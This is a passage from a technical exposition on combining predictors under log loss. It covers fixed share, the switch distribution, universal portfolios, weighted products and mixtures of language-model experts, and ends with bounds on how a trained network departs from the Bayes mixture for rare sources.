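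The three terms account for specifying the components, making the switches, and not switching at the remaining tokens. If α equals the schedule's actual switching rate, (m − 1)/(T − 1), the last two terms add up to about (m − 1)(ln((T − 1)/(m − 1)) + 1). With few switches, each one adds roughly ln N plus the logarithm of the average segment length to the total.

We can use this to check whether switching would help in the example of the private letters. Suppose that they come in bursts of 100 tokens, one burst in every 1,000 tokens. Using B for a burst reduces the loss by 35 nats, and switching to B and back adds about 16, so fixed share does better. With bursts of 10 tokens, one in every 100, using B reduces the loss by 3.5 nats and switching adds about 11. The two amounts are equal for bursts of about 40 tokens. Fixed share can therefore follow a person from one letter to the next, but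 the bound doesn't guarantee any gain from switches within a sentence.

Step 3 also keeps every weight at or above α/N, so a component needs to gain at most about ln(N/α) nats to catch up, however far it has fallen behind. With two components and α = 0.001, that is 7.6 nats, whereas under Bayes' rule B would need 100 nats after 10,000 tokens.

This minimum weight gives a guarantee for every stretch of the text, which the Bayes mixture lacks. On any n consecutive tokens, fixed share's loss exceeds any component's by at most ln(N/α) + (n − 1) ln(1/(1 − α)). With ten components, α = 0.0001 and a stretch of 1,000 tokens, this bound is 11.6 nats. Koolen and de Rooij cite a proof that no other algorithm can guarantee a smaller excess on all stretches at once.

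### The switch distribution

Fixed share requires choosing α in advance, and a bad choice adds loss at every token. It also never stops redistributing weight, so its regret keeps growing after the best component has stopped changing.

Van Erven and colleagues' *switch distribution* uses a prior under which switching eventually stops. A schedule has m segments with probability θ^(m−1)(1 − θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. The prior for the time t of a switch can be 1/(t(t + 1)), rescaled to cover only times after the previous switch. For a finite pool, the prior can give each component an equal chance in every segment.

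The algorithm stores two weights for each component. The open weight, initially θ/N, belongs to schedules that will switch again. The settled weight, initially (1 − θ)/N, belongs to schedules that have made their last switch. At token n, the algorithm does the following.

1. Predict with the average of the components' probabilities, weighting each component by the sum of its two weights, rescaled so that the sums add up to 1.
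2. When the token occurs, multiply both of a component's weights by the probability that it gave to the token.
3. Move a fraction 1/(n + 1) of every open weight into a common pot.
4. Divide the pot equally among the components, adding a fraction θ of each share to the open weight and the rest to the settled weight.

The switch distribution's running time is proportional to N times the number of tokens, as for the Bayes mixture. With θ = 1/2, the schedule that changes models once, at character 100,000 of *Dorian Gray*, has a prior weight of about 2⁻³⁷. The switch distribution's loss is therefore at most about 37 bits above that schedule's, so it achieves nearly all of the 40,000-bit saving that the Bayes mixture misses.

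The log N bound still holds with a small added term. Schedules that never switch have a total prior weight of 1 − θ, so the switch distribution's loss is at most ln(1/(1 − θ)) above the Bayes mixture's, which is 1 bit when θ = 1/2. Van Erven and colleagues also prove that if the data come from one of the models, the weight still converges on that model, under conditions only slightly stronger than those for Bayes' rule.

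Even with a prior that strongly favours switching, one component can end up with nearly all the weight. In *Learning with Random Learning Rates*, Blier, Wolinski and Ollivier (2018) trained an image classifier with ten copies of its final layer, each with a different learning rate, and combined the copies by the switch distribution with θ = 0.999. The weights of the three copies with the highest learning rates soon fell to zero. A copy with a moderately high rate then briefly had the most weight, but after about 4,000 images one with a slightly lower rate had a weight close to 1. The method therefore settled on a single copy, much as Bayes' rule would.

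The next table compares regret bounds for ten components, 100,000 tokens and a competitor that switches four times. The bounds follow from the priors and from Koolen and de Rooij's theorems.

| Method | Limit on regret (nats) |
|---|---|
| Fixed share, α = 0.00004 (the competitor's own rate) | 56 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 1,035 |
| Fixed share with α learned from the data | 62 |
| Fixed share with α falling roughly as 1/t | 70 |
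| Switch distribution, θ = 1/2 | 73 |

Avoiding the choice of α adds little loss compared with choosing it badly. Of the three methods that avoid the choice, learning α has the tightest limit on extra loss, but its running time grows with the square of the text's length. The limit for the switch distribution depends on when the last switch happens, so it stops growing after that.

None of these methods reduces the regret for returning to a component that has already done well. *Mixing Past Posteriors*, a method by Olivier Bousquet and Warmuth, also gives some weight back to such components, which would make it easier to follow a person who alternates between a few moods or roles. Koolen and de Rooij put its regret on the order of u ln N + m ln T, where u is the number of different components the competitor uses. If someone moves between two of 1,000 components over 50 segments, the regret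 from identifying the components falls from 50 ln 1,000, about 345 nats, to a small multiple of 2 ln 1,000, about 14 nats.

### The best fixed weighted average

An average of the components can do well even when no schedule with few switches does. Suppose a person alternates daily between milk and lemon in their tea. Component A always gives milk probability 0.9 and lemon 0.1, and component B gives the reverse. Each component loses 0.11 nats on the days it favors the right choice and 2.30 on the others, for a total of 1,204 nats over 1,000 days. An equal average of the two gives milk and lemon probability 1/2 each day and loses only 693 nats.

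The Bayes mixture loses 1,204 nats, the same as each component. On the first day it gives milk probability 1/2. After the person takes milk, A's weight is 0.9, so the mixture gives lemon only 0.18 the next day, when the person takes it. The weights are then equal again, and the cycle repeats. The mixture has zero regret to the best component, but it does much worse than an average that keeps the weights equal.

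Here the competitor uses the same weights λ₁, …, λ_N at every step. In a 1991 paper about investment, Thomas Cover showed how to do nearly as well as the best fixed weights without knowing them in advance. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the connection to prediction. Each component plays the role of a stock, and its return on a given day is the probability it gave to that day's outcome.

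An investor who splits money equally among the stocks and then never trades corresponds to the Bayes mixture. If one stock outperforms the rest for long enough, nearly all the money ends up in it. An investor who trades every day to restore fixed proportions has a *constant rebalanced portfolio*, which corresponds to a fixed weighted average. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numeraire portfolio* (2016) describes Cover's *universal portfolio*, which spreads the starting money over all constant rebalanced portfolios and then never moves money between them.

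For prediction, this is a Bayes mixture over all possible weights λ. At each step, component i's weight is the average of λᵢ over all λ, where each λ counts in proportion to its prior weight times the probability that its weighted average of the components gave to the text so far.

*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) restates a result of Cover and Erik Ordentlich that, with two components and a suitable prior over λ, the regret to the best fixed average after T steps is at most ½ ln(T + 1) + ln 2. In the tea example, this bound is 4.1 nats after 1,000 days, so the universal portfolio's total loss is at most about 697 nats. With N components, the regret grows as (N − 1)/2 times ln T, because there are N − 1 weights to learn and each adds about ½ ln T. The amount per weight is ½ ln T because T observations determine a weight only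 to within about 1/√T.

The proof again uses schedules and requires no assumptions about the text. A fixed weighted average gives the same probabilities as picking a component at random before each token, with chances λ. Its probability for the whole text is therefore a sum over schedules, each weighted by the product of the chances of its picks. The universal portfolio's probability is the same sum, except that each product is averaged over λ. The ratio between matching terms depends only on how often each component appears in the schedule, and the regret cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest such ratio. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (2022) states the general principle that choosing a portfolio is no harder than the corresponding problem of predicting symbols under log loss.

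*Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026) notes that no method can improve on this logarithmic order of growth against adversarial data. For ten components and 100,000 tokens, (N − 1)/2 times ln T is about 52 nats, which averaging more than recovers if it saves even 0.001 nats per token. For 1,000 components the regret can reach thousands of nats, compared with 6.9 nats for matching the best single component.

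Computation is a more serious obstacle. According to Koolen and de Rooij, an exact implementation for N components must track about t^(N−1) states at step t. With ten components, that is about 10²⁷ states after 1,000 tokens. Larger pools therefore need approximations or other algorithms, whose guarantees may rest on extra assumptions.

The Bayes mixture, fixed share and the universal portfolio are all predictors, so a designer who can run all three can combine them with another Bayes mixture instead of choosing one. With equal prior weights, the combination's total loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, above that of the best of the three.

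### Weighted products

Another way to combine predictors is to multiply their probabilities. With weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and sum to 1, a *weighted product* gives the next symbol a the probability

r(a) = (1/Z) Πᵢ pᵢ(a)^λᵢ

where Z is the sum of the products over all symbols, so that the probabilities r(a) sum to 1. In the tea example with equal weights, milk and lemon each get √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 before the division by Z = 0.6, so the result is 1/2 each, as with the average. The two methods differ more when one component nearly rules something out. If A gives a word 0.2 and B gives it 0.000002, the equal average is 0.1, but the product is about 0.0006 before rescaling. If B gives the word zero, so does the product.

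Taking logarithms shows what the product guarantees:

loss of the product = Σᵢ λᵢ × (loss of component i) + ln Z

*Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that Z is at most 1, so ln Z is never positive. The product therefore loses no more on any token than the weighted average of the components' losses. This holds for any text, but it is much weaker than the log N bound. If B loses 1 nat per token more than A, equal weights guarantee only that the product loses at most half a nat per token more than A, and the total gap can grow with the length of the text.

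Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with the best weights, the product's expected loss is no higher than that of the best component. This guarantee is weak, because the weights can always be set to give the best component a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The result also provides no way to find good weights before seeing the text.

In the experiments, they combined a language model with a simple counter, which gives each symbol a probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has appeared. They fitted the weight to a single 2,048-byte sample of the new kind of text. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. The small transformers (a type of neural network) had trained only on Wikipedia.

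| Language model | Text | Model alone | Counter alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | Python code | 65.67 | 64.65 | 53.94 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | Python code | 41.02 | 64.65 | 36.61 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | Wikipedia | 18.53 | 66.03 | 18.52 |
| GPT-2 | Mathematics problems | 17.68 | 66.41 | 17.55 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Python code | 5.61 | 47.54 | 5.57 |

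On Python code, the product of two poor predictors did far better than either. The 3.2-million-parameter transformer alone was clearly worse than gzip, a standard compression program that reached 36.72%, but the product that included it was very slightly better. The gains almost disappeared on familiar text and with the larger models. Zhang and colleagues note that the components need to be diverse, because a stronger model takes the weight away from a weaker one that resembles it. They compared products with the individual models, standard compressors and further training, but not with weighted averages, so the results don't show that multiplying is better than averaging.

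The fitted weights were good but not always the best. For the smallest transformer on code, fitting the weight to one sample gave 54.35% on average over ten runs, while the best weight from a search over the whole range gave 53.90%. On Shakespeare, the 3.2-million-parameter transformer and the counter together reached 31.29%, and adding two smaller transformers raised this to 31.35%. The best weights could not have raised it, since the two added transformers could have been given weights of zero.

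Learning the weights of a product as the text goes along is harder than learning the weights of an average, because a single component that gives almost no probability to what happens can make the loss very large. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) studies this problem assuming that the components are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% probability, for example, happen 30% of the time. The universal portfolio's guarantee for averages doesn't require calibration.

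The designer can still get a worst-case guarantee by treating whole products as components. With two predictors, the weight of the first can be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. This gives 101 products, and a Bayes mixture over them loses at most ln 101, or 4.6 nats, more than the best of them on any text. The weights 0 and 1 reproduce the original predictors, so the guarantee covers them too. The extra computation is modest because all the products use the same two sets of probabilities. With ten predictors, the same spacing gives about four trillion products. The regret bound would still be only 29 nats, but calculating that many products at every token would be impractical.

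## Mixing trained language models in practice

A Bayes mixture of N language models has a total log loss within log N of its best component's if four conditions hold. The designer fixes the prior weights before the text begins. All the models assign probabilities to the same set of next tokens. The mixture predicts with the weighted average of those probabilities. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each token. Since 2021, researchers have combined trained language models in many ways, mostly to make training cheaper or to raise test scores, and several of their shortcuts break one of these conditions.

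### Experts for different kinds of text

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built DEMix, a language model with interchangeable parts. Like most language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers. In every layer, they replaced one large group of parameters with eight alternatives, each trained on a single kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments or product reviews. The rest of the network is shared. Running it with only the alternatives trained on one kind of text gives an *expert* in that kind of text.

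When DEMix reads a new text, nobody tells it which expert to use. It weights the experts by Bayes' rule, based on the text so far. It works in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and "the text so far" means the current block, so each block starts again from the prior. Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors:

- The uniform prior gives each expert 1/8.
- The updating prior is a moving average of the weights at the ends of earlier blocks, in which each block counts 0.3 times as much as the one after it.
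- The cached prior comes from 100 blocks of similar text (102,400 tokens) that the system reads in advance, and then stays fixed.

The table shows *perplexity*, which is e to the power of the average log loss per token in nats. A perplexity of 17 corresponds to 2.83 nats per token, the same loss as giving 17 tokens equal probability. Lower perplexity is better, and a 1% difference is about 0.01 nats per token. The figures are averages over eight kinds of text that the training data did not include, such as tweets, contracts and computer code. The systems in each column took about the same amount of computation to train.

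| Method | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, equal amounts of each kind of text | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single expert for each kind of text | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal average of the experts | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Bayes' rule, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Bayes' rule, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Bayes' rule, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

Mixing worked much better than using one expert, but at the larger size the best mixture was barely better than a single network.

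With the uniform prior, the mixture beat the best single expert by roughly 0.12 nats per token, which was possible because it restarted at each block. Within a block, a Bayes mixture loses at least as much as the best expert for that block, and here at most ln 8 more, which is 2.08 nats or 0.002 per token. The mixture's advantage over any fixed expert can therefore come only from blocks in which a different expert did better.

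It isn't entirely clear whether DEMix meets the averaging condition. The paper's equations average the experts' next-token probabilities, but the accompanying illustration shows the weights applied inside the network, to the outputs of the interchangeable parts. The log N bound covers only the first version. In the second, later layers transform the combined outputs, so the result need not be an average of the experts' probabilities.

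Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, removed this doubt by making the experts completely separate models. They partly trained one "seed" model, copied it eight times and trained each copy further on one kind of text. They then averaged the copies' output probabilities, weighted by Bayes' rule with a cached prior. With 1.3 billion parameters per expert, the average perplexity on the eight kinds of training text was 13.0, against 13.7 for DEMix and 14.2 for a single network. On eight kinds not used in training, the figures were 16.3, 17.6 and 18.4. The expert with the highest posterior weight, used alone, reached 13.8 on the training kinds, so mixing reduced the loss by about 0.06 nats per token.

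Li and colleagues also trained eight experts on random samples of the pooled text. Averaging these gave a perplexity of 17.4 on the kinds of text used in training, much worse than the single network. The regret bound is the same for this pool as for the specialised one, but a guarantee of matching the best expert is of little use when all eight are weak and similar.

Averaging the experts' parameters instead of their predictions produces one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single expert. This network's perplexity was 13.4 with posterior weights and 18.0 with equal weights. When the experts did not share a seed model, it rose into the thousands. Dominance does not bound the averaged network's loss, because it relies on adding up probabilities and a network's probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters.

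### How the weighting rule changes the bound

Restarting from a uniform prior allows up to ln N of regret in every block, instead of once for the whole text. A cached prior allows up to ln(1/w) per block, where w is the expert's cached weight. Using a cached prior still gives a proper Bayes mixture within each block, because the prior is fixed before the test text begins, but it requires a representative sample of the text to be predicted. To imitate a person, a designer would need something like 100,000 tokens of that person's writing, or perhaps half as many, since DEMix's weights usually settled after about 50 blocks. If the sample consists of business letters and leaves the expert on private letters with a weight of one in a million, each block of private letters can add 13.8 nats to the regret.

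The moving average raises the ln N limit on regret slightly, by at most ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, for each new block. This is because the latest block makes up at least 0.7 of the average, so every expert starts a block with at least 0.7 times the weight it had at the end of the previous one, whereas under Bayes' rule it would keep all of that weight. In return, an expert that has fallen behind can recover sooner, because its starting weight shrinks by a factor of at most about three per block, however badly it predicts. The rule is a block-by-block form of Bousquet and Warmuth's Mixing Past Posteriors.

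Running every expert takes a lot of computation, so designers often keep only the few with the highest weights. Li and colleagues extended their system to 64 experts and found that the top eight predicted almost as well as all 64. This works well on average, but the guarantee no longer covers any expert that the system drops, because dropping an expert amounts to giving it a prior weight of zero. Suppose the system drops an expert with a weight of 0.01, and that expert gives the next word a probability of 0.5 while the others give it one in a million. The full mixture would lose 5.3 nats on that word, and the reduced one would lose 13.8. If the system no longer runs the dropped expert, it also can't detect that the expert would have been right.

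Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, no longer used the experts' predictions to set their weights. Their method sorts the training documents into clusters with similar vocabulary and trains one expert per cluster. For each new token, an expert's weight depends on the distance between the recent text and the centre of that expert's cluster. The system can therefore choose experts before running any of them, and needs no sample of text in advance. With 1.3 billion parameters per expert and 168 billion tokens of training text, 16 clusters gave the lowest perplexity. Using only the nearest two or four experts worked about as well as using all 16. With four active experts, the system matched a single network of 6.7 billion parameters that had used 3.5 times as much computation in training.

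The cluster weights do not depend on past losses, so the proof of the log N bound does not apply. If an expert's weight is always 1/2, the weighted average can still lose up to 0.69 nats more than that expert on every token. In the experiments, choosing experts by how well they did on a few worked examples gave higher accuracy on text classification tasks than choosing them by cluster, which hints that performance is the better guide. A designer who wants both cluster weights and a loss guarantee can include the cluster-weighted ensemble as one more component of a Bayes mixture, but this requires running every expert.

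The next table gives the limits on regret relative to a single expert for a pool of eight and a text of 100 blocks. These limits follow from the weighting rules, not from experiments.

| Weighting rule | Limit on total regret (nats) |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule over the whole text, equal priors | 2.1 |
| Cached prior, expert's weight 0.8 | 22 |
| Moving average, decay 0.3 | 37 |
| Uniform prior, restarted every block | 208 |
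| Cluster similarity, expert's weight always 1/2 | 71,000 |
| Top few experts only, this expert dropped | none |

Even 208 nats is small for a text of 102,400 tokens. With restarting, the same limit also holds against a competitor that picks the best expert for each block, a benefit the table leaves out.

Weighting by past predictions can also be justified by where the text comes from. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that when data is drawn from several domains in fixed proportions, the best possible predictor is a weighted average of the best predictors for the separate domains. Each domain's weight is its Bayes posterior, with the proportions as the prior. Their own method uses fixed weights because it has to compare many candidate proportions, and with fixed weights it can reuse stored probabilities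 without running the experts again.

These bounds hold even when the experts differ in size. Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025), in *HDEE*, compared three ensembles with the same training budget, each with three experts. The experts were alike in the first ensemble, while those for harder material were larger in the second and trained for longer in the third. Of the several priors tried, a uniform one worked best. One of the two unequal ensembles had the lowest perplexity on 20 of 21 datasets, but seven of those were ties. On these seven, all from Wikipedia, one expert that was identical in all three ensembles had nearly all the posterior weight. The bound predicts such ties, because ln 3 nats spread over 1,024 tokens changes the perplexity by only about 0.1%.

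The other differences were mostly small and did not all go the same way. On court opinions, which they classed as easy, the smallest models had a perplexity of 67.7 with equal experts, 64.7 when training times varied and 74.2 when sizes varied. The last figure is high because an expert with half the usual number of parameters handled the easy material.

### Models with different vocabularies

The experts above all divide text into tokens the same way, but models from different developers usually don't. One may treat " world" as a single token, while another splits it into " wor" and "ld". Their next-token probabilities then refer to different events, so averaging them makes no sense. But both models give probabilities to the same texts, so a designer can convert each one into a predictor of the next *byte*. A byte is a unit of computer storage with 256 possible values, and an ordinary English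 letter takes one byte.

The obvious conversion, adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text, is impractical because almost any word can be split in dozens of ways. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, use the fact that a model trains on only one of these splits, the one produced by its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The model predicts poorly after other splits. In their example, a model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" only 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because its training data never split the word there.

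For a text that ends in "hypot", their method finds the probability of each possible next byte as follows.

1. List the token sequences that spell the text, allowing the last token to run past the end. One might finish with "hyp" and "othesis", for example.
2. Remove every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. For byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenizer, it is enough to check each pair of neighbouring tokens.
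3. Calculate the model's probability for each remaining sequence.
4. Group the sequences by the first byte after "hypot", add up the probabilities in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.

The remaining sequences differ only in their last few tokens, so the model can process the earlier part once. In a test with texts that averaged 23.5 tokens, the method processed 0.72 extra tokens per text. The next most efficient exact method needed 2.09 extra tokens, and listing every division of the text into tokens would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰. A system that generates byte by byte incurs this overhead at every byte. If a token averages four bytes, the system processes roughly three extra tokens for each token of text, and each model in the pool has its own overhead.

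The conversion is exact except for any probability the model gives to divisions of the text into tokens that its tokenizer would never produce. Once every model predicts bytes, the log N bound holds relative to the converted models, and it stays the same even though the text now contains several times as many symbols.

### Drawing text from a mixture

An imitator has to produce text as well as predict it. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, show that sampling from a weighted average of N models requires running only one of them for each token. Their method picks a model at random for each token, with probabilities equal to the weights, and draws the token from that model alone. As in the proof for the universal portfolio, this gives every token exactly its probability under the weighted average. A model that has not been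 picked for several tokens must process them before generating its next one, but it can do so in one pass that takes about as long as generating a single token.

In tests on one type of processor, the method was 1.78 times as fast as ordinary averaging for one pair of models and 2.68 times as fast for one group of three, with about the same accuracy. The method doesn't work if the system always outputs the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, because finding the token with the highest average probability requires every model's probabilities.

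Fu and colleagues sampled from an average with fixed weights rather than from a Bayes mixture. They also restricted the choice to the 5 or 10 top-ranked tokens. This gives every other token probability zero, so a predictor built that way would have infinite loss as soon as a person wrote one of them.

Sampling from a Bayes mixture is even simpler. After a record x of the demonstrator's behaviour, the mixture's probability for a whole reply y is

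ξ(y | x) = Σᵢ vᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

where vᵢ is the posterior weight of model i after x. The imitator can therefore pick one model according to these weights and let it write the entire reply. Picking a new model for every token gives something quite different. If A has weight 0.9 and B has 0.1, A writes the whole of nine replies in ten under the Bayes mixture. With a new draw for each token, A would write the whole of a 100-token reply only about once in 38,000 attempts.

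Every model still has to run when new text from the demonstrator arrives, since the update uses the probability each one assigns to that text. But each can score a finished passage in one pass, which is much faster than generating it.

### Whole strings, products and test accuracy

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes combining models token by token from combining the probabilities they give to complete strings. Averaging the string probabilities gives the Bayes mixture, and updating the models' weights after each token gives the right next-token probabilities. Products have no such weight-updating shortcut. Multiplying two models' probabilities and rescaling at every token produces a different distribution from multiplying their probabilities for whole strings and rescaling once.

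Chan and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The token-by-token product gives too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. The string-level product favours "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author. They compared each product's scores for 200 completions with the scores from a single prompt asking directly for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.96 for the string-level product and 0.09 for the token-by-token product.

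Calculating a string-level product exactly would mean summing over every possible string. *Sequential Monte Carlo* approximates it with a small population of partial strings.

1. Start with several empty strings of equal weight.
2. Extend each string by one symbol, drawn from an easily computed distribution such as the token-by-token product.
3. Adjust each string's weight to correct for the difference between that distribution and the intended one.
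4. If a few strings have most of the weight, draw a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that promising strings multiply and poor ones disappear.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every string is complete.

As the number of strings grows, their weighted distribution approaches the intended one. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten strings, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined either two models or two prompts for the same model, and tested them on database queries, school mathematics, sorting words, structured data and multiple-choice questions. Products, and a related rule that takes the minimum of the models' probabilities, were more accurate than averages and usually beat the better of the two components. The multiple-choice questions were an exception. Chan and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or dialogue, which are closer to imitating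 a person.

Drawing from a string-level average amounts to picking one model at random and letting it write the whole answer, so the expected accuracy is the weighted mean of the models' accuracies and can't exceed the best model's. Averages that switch models within an answer don't have this limit. In Fu and colleagues' tests, two models that each solved just under 80% of a set of school mathematics problems solved about 83% together. That figure may be somewhat high, because they tried weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result.

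High accuracy does not imply low log loss, because accuracy depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while log loss depends on the probability of whatever the person actually says. Suppose a question has one correct answer and two wrong ones. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and model B gives 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. An equal average gives the correct answer 0.60. The equally weighted product gives it 0.83, because the two models' probabilities match for the correct answer and differ for the wrong ones.

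The product is clearly better for a system that answers questions. But suppose the aim is to imitate a person who makes the mistakes A predicts, as often as A predicts them. The product gives this person's usual mistake a probability of 0.09, compared with A's 0.39, and its expected loss is 0.37 nats higher than A's on each question. After 100 such questions the expected gap is 37 nats, while the total loss of an equally weighted Bayes mixture of A and B can never exceed A's by more than 0.69 nats.

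## An explicit mixture compared with one network trained to act like it

A Bayes mixture of separate models has to run every model whenever new text arrives. The alternative is to train a single network on text from many sources so that it does the averaging internally. If training succeeded completely, the network would give exactly the mixture's predictions with the computation of one model. Real training always leaves a small error, which can invalidate the guarantee for rare sources.

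### Why training on many sources leads to a mixture

Suppose a designer produces each training sequence by picking source i with probability wᵢ and then drawing a sequence x from that source's distribution pᵢ. The network receives x without a source label, so its training sequences follow a single distribution, ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x), which is the Bayes mixture of the sources.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower its average log loss. If ρ(x) is the probability that the network gives to x, then

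average log loss = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

H(ξ) is the mixture's average loss, which training the network cannot change. The KL divergence D(ξ‖ρ) is smallest when ρ equals ξ, so a network with the lowest possible loss makes the same predictions as the mixture.

For example, suppose half the customers in the training data take milk in their tea with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.5. After a customer orders tea with milk three times, a perfectly trained network gives milk a probability of 0.74 for the next order, as the Bayes mixture does. The network's parameters stay fixed while it reads the orders. It adjusts to the customer by computing its prediction from the text so far, and it need not contain a list of posterior weights to do this.

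### Training towards Solomonoff's mixture

If the sources are all possible programs, weighted by length, the same reasoning leads to Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on this principle. Sampling programs with these weights is easy, because a machine given random bits as its program will run any particular k-bit program with probability 2⁻ᵏ. But some programs run forever, so they capped the program's length, running time and output. They prove that the distribution of the data these programs generate approaches Solomonoff's mixture as the caps and the number of samples grow. A network trained on the data also approaches the mixture, but only if it can represent the mixture and training finds that representation, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

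Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that a designer can sample programs from almost any other computable distribution that gives every program a positive probability, and the resulting mixture still dominates everything that Solomonoff's mixture dominates. In their seven-instruction programming language, sampling this way raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

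Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture to check a network against it, so their clearest test used simpler sources, in which each binary symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. For these sources, an efficient algorithm called Context Tree Weighting calculates the exact Bayes mixture. The largest transformer matched this algorithm on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. An explicit mixture doesn't have this weakness, because its bound on regret is the same at every length.

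On the outputs of random programs, all the networks had a lower loss than an upper limit calculated from the programs' lengths, although Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this limit as loose. Regret was higher on sequences produced by longer programs. The transformers became slightly more accurate on tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The size of the training set suggests one reason for caution about longer programs. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences, so a program with a sampling probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ had about one chance in 17,000 of being sampled even once. An explicit mixture that gave this program a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ would have a total log loss at most 40 bits higher than the program's. A network that was never trained on the program's output can predict it well only by generalising from other programs.

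### How a small training error can grow

Li and Teng calculate how much of the mixture's guarantee an imperfect network keeps. Let η be a limit, in bits, on the network's average extra loss over the mixture for a whole sequence, so that D(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. For a source μ with prior weight w, they prove that

D(μ‖ρ) ≤ 1.58 × ( log(1/w) + η/w )

where 1.58 is e/(e − 1) and the logarithm is to base 2. For the exact mixture, the limit is just log(1/w).

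The term η/w appears because only a fraction w of the training sequences come from μ. If all of the network's extra loss falls on those sequences, an average extra loss of η over all sequences becomes η/w on them. The network can also predict the other sources slightly better than the mixture does by predicting μ worse, and the factor of 1.58 allows for this.

The table gives the limits in bits when η = 0.01.

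| | One of ten equally weighted sources | Source with weight 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture, log(1/w) | 3.3 | 20 |
| Added term, η/w | 0.1 | 10,486 |
| Limit for the network | 5.4 | 16,600 |

With ten sources, the network is nearly as good as the mixture. But for a source that supplies about one training sequence in a million, the network's limit is hundreds of times higher than the mixture's.

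An η of 0.01 bits is also very hard to achieve, because η is a total for the whole sequence. A network that loses just 0.001 bits per token more than the mixture has an η of 1 bit after 1,000 tokens. For the source with weight 2⁻²⁰, the limit η/w is then about a million bits. Spreading the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would lose only about 15,600 bits on the same text, so the limit excludes nothing.

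### The rare-prefix construction

Li and Teng show that a network can be this bad, so these limits don't merely reflect a weak proof. Their construction uses a source that always produces the same binary sequence z.

1. Choose an opening stretch y of z to which the mixture gives a small probability q.
2. Let the network copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except after y.
3. For the next N symbols of z after y, let the network give 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each.

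A training sequence begins with y only with probability q, and when it does, each altered prediction adds at most 1 bit to the loss. The average extra loss is therefore at most qN bits. But a sequence from the chosen source always begins with y, and the network loses 1 bit on each of the N symbols.

Suppose the source has weight 2⁻²⁰ and no other source can produce y, so q is also 2⁻²⁰. With η = 0.01, N can be as high as 10,485. After y, the exact mixture has put all its weight on the right source and loses nothing more. The network does no better than a coin toss for 10,485 predictions in a row, however plain the pattern becomes. Li and Teng prove that, for Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many sources have openings rare enough for this to work, so the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

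Nothing in training specifically favors this exact network, but the average loss barely penalizes it. If the demonstrator writes in a way that is rare in the training data, a network could predict nearly everyone else well and still fail on this person's letters.

### Averages, families and fine-tuning

The network does much better on average. If the test sources come from the same prior as the training sources, its expected extra loss over the mixture is at most η. This is consistent with the construction, since an extra loss of 10,485 bits on a source with weight 2⁻²⁰ adds only 0.01 bits to the average. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but badly in some rare situations.

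The average result holds for log loss and for squared differences in probability, but not for squared Hellinger distance. In Li and Teng's counterexample, a source with weight 3/4 produces only 1s and a source with weight 1/4 produces only 0s. The mixture gives a probability of 3/4 that the first symbol is 1, but 9/10 would minimise the average squared Hellinger distance. If a network's probability is slightly below 3/4, this average increases by an amount proportional to √η instead of η, which is about 0.0019 when η is 0.0001 bits.

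Li and Teng also cover tests on one family of sources. The extra error, averaged over the family, is then of order log(1/w) + η/w, where w is the family's combined weight. A demonstrator who resembles many people in the training data therefore belongs to a group with a stronger guarantee, although a guarantee on the group's average doesn't bound each member's error.

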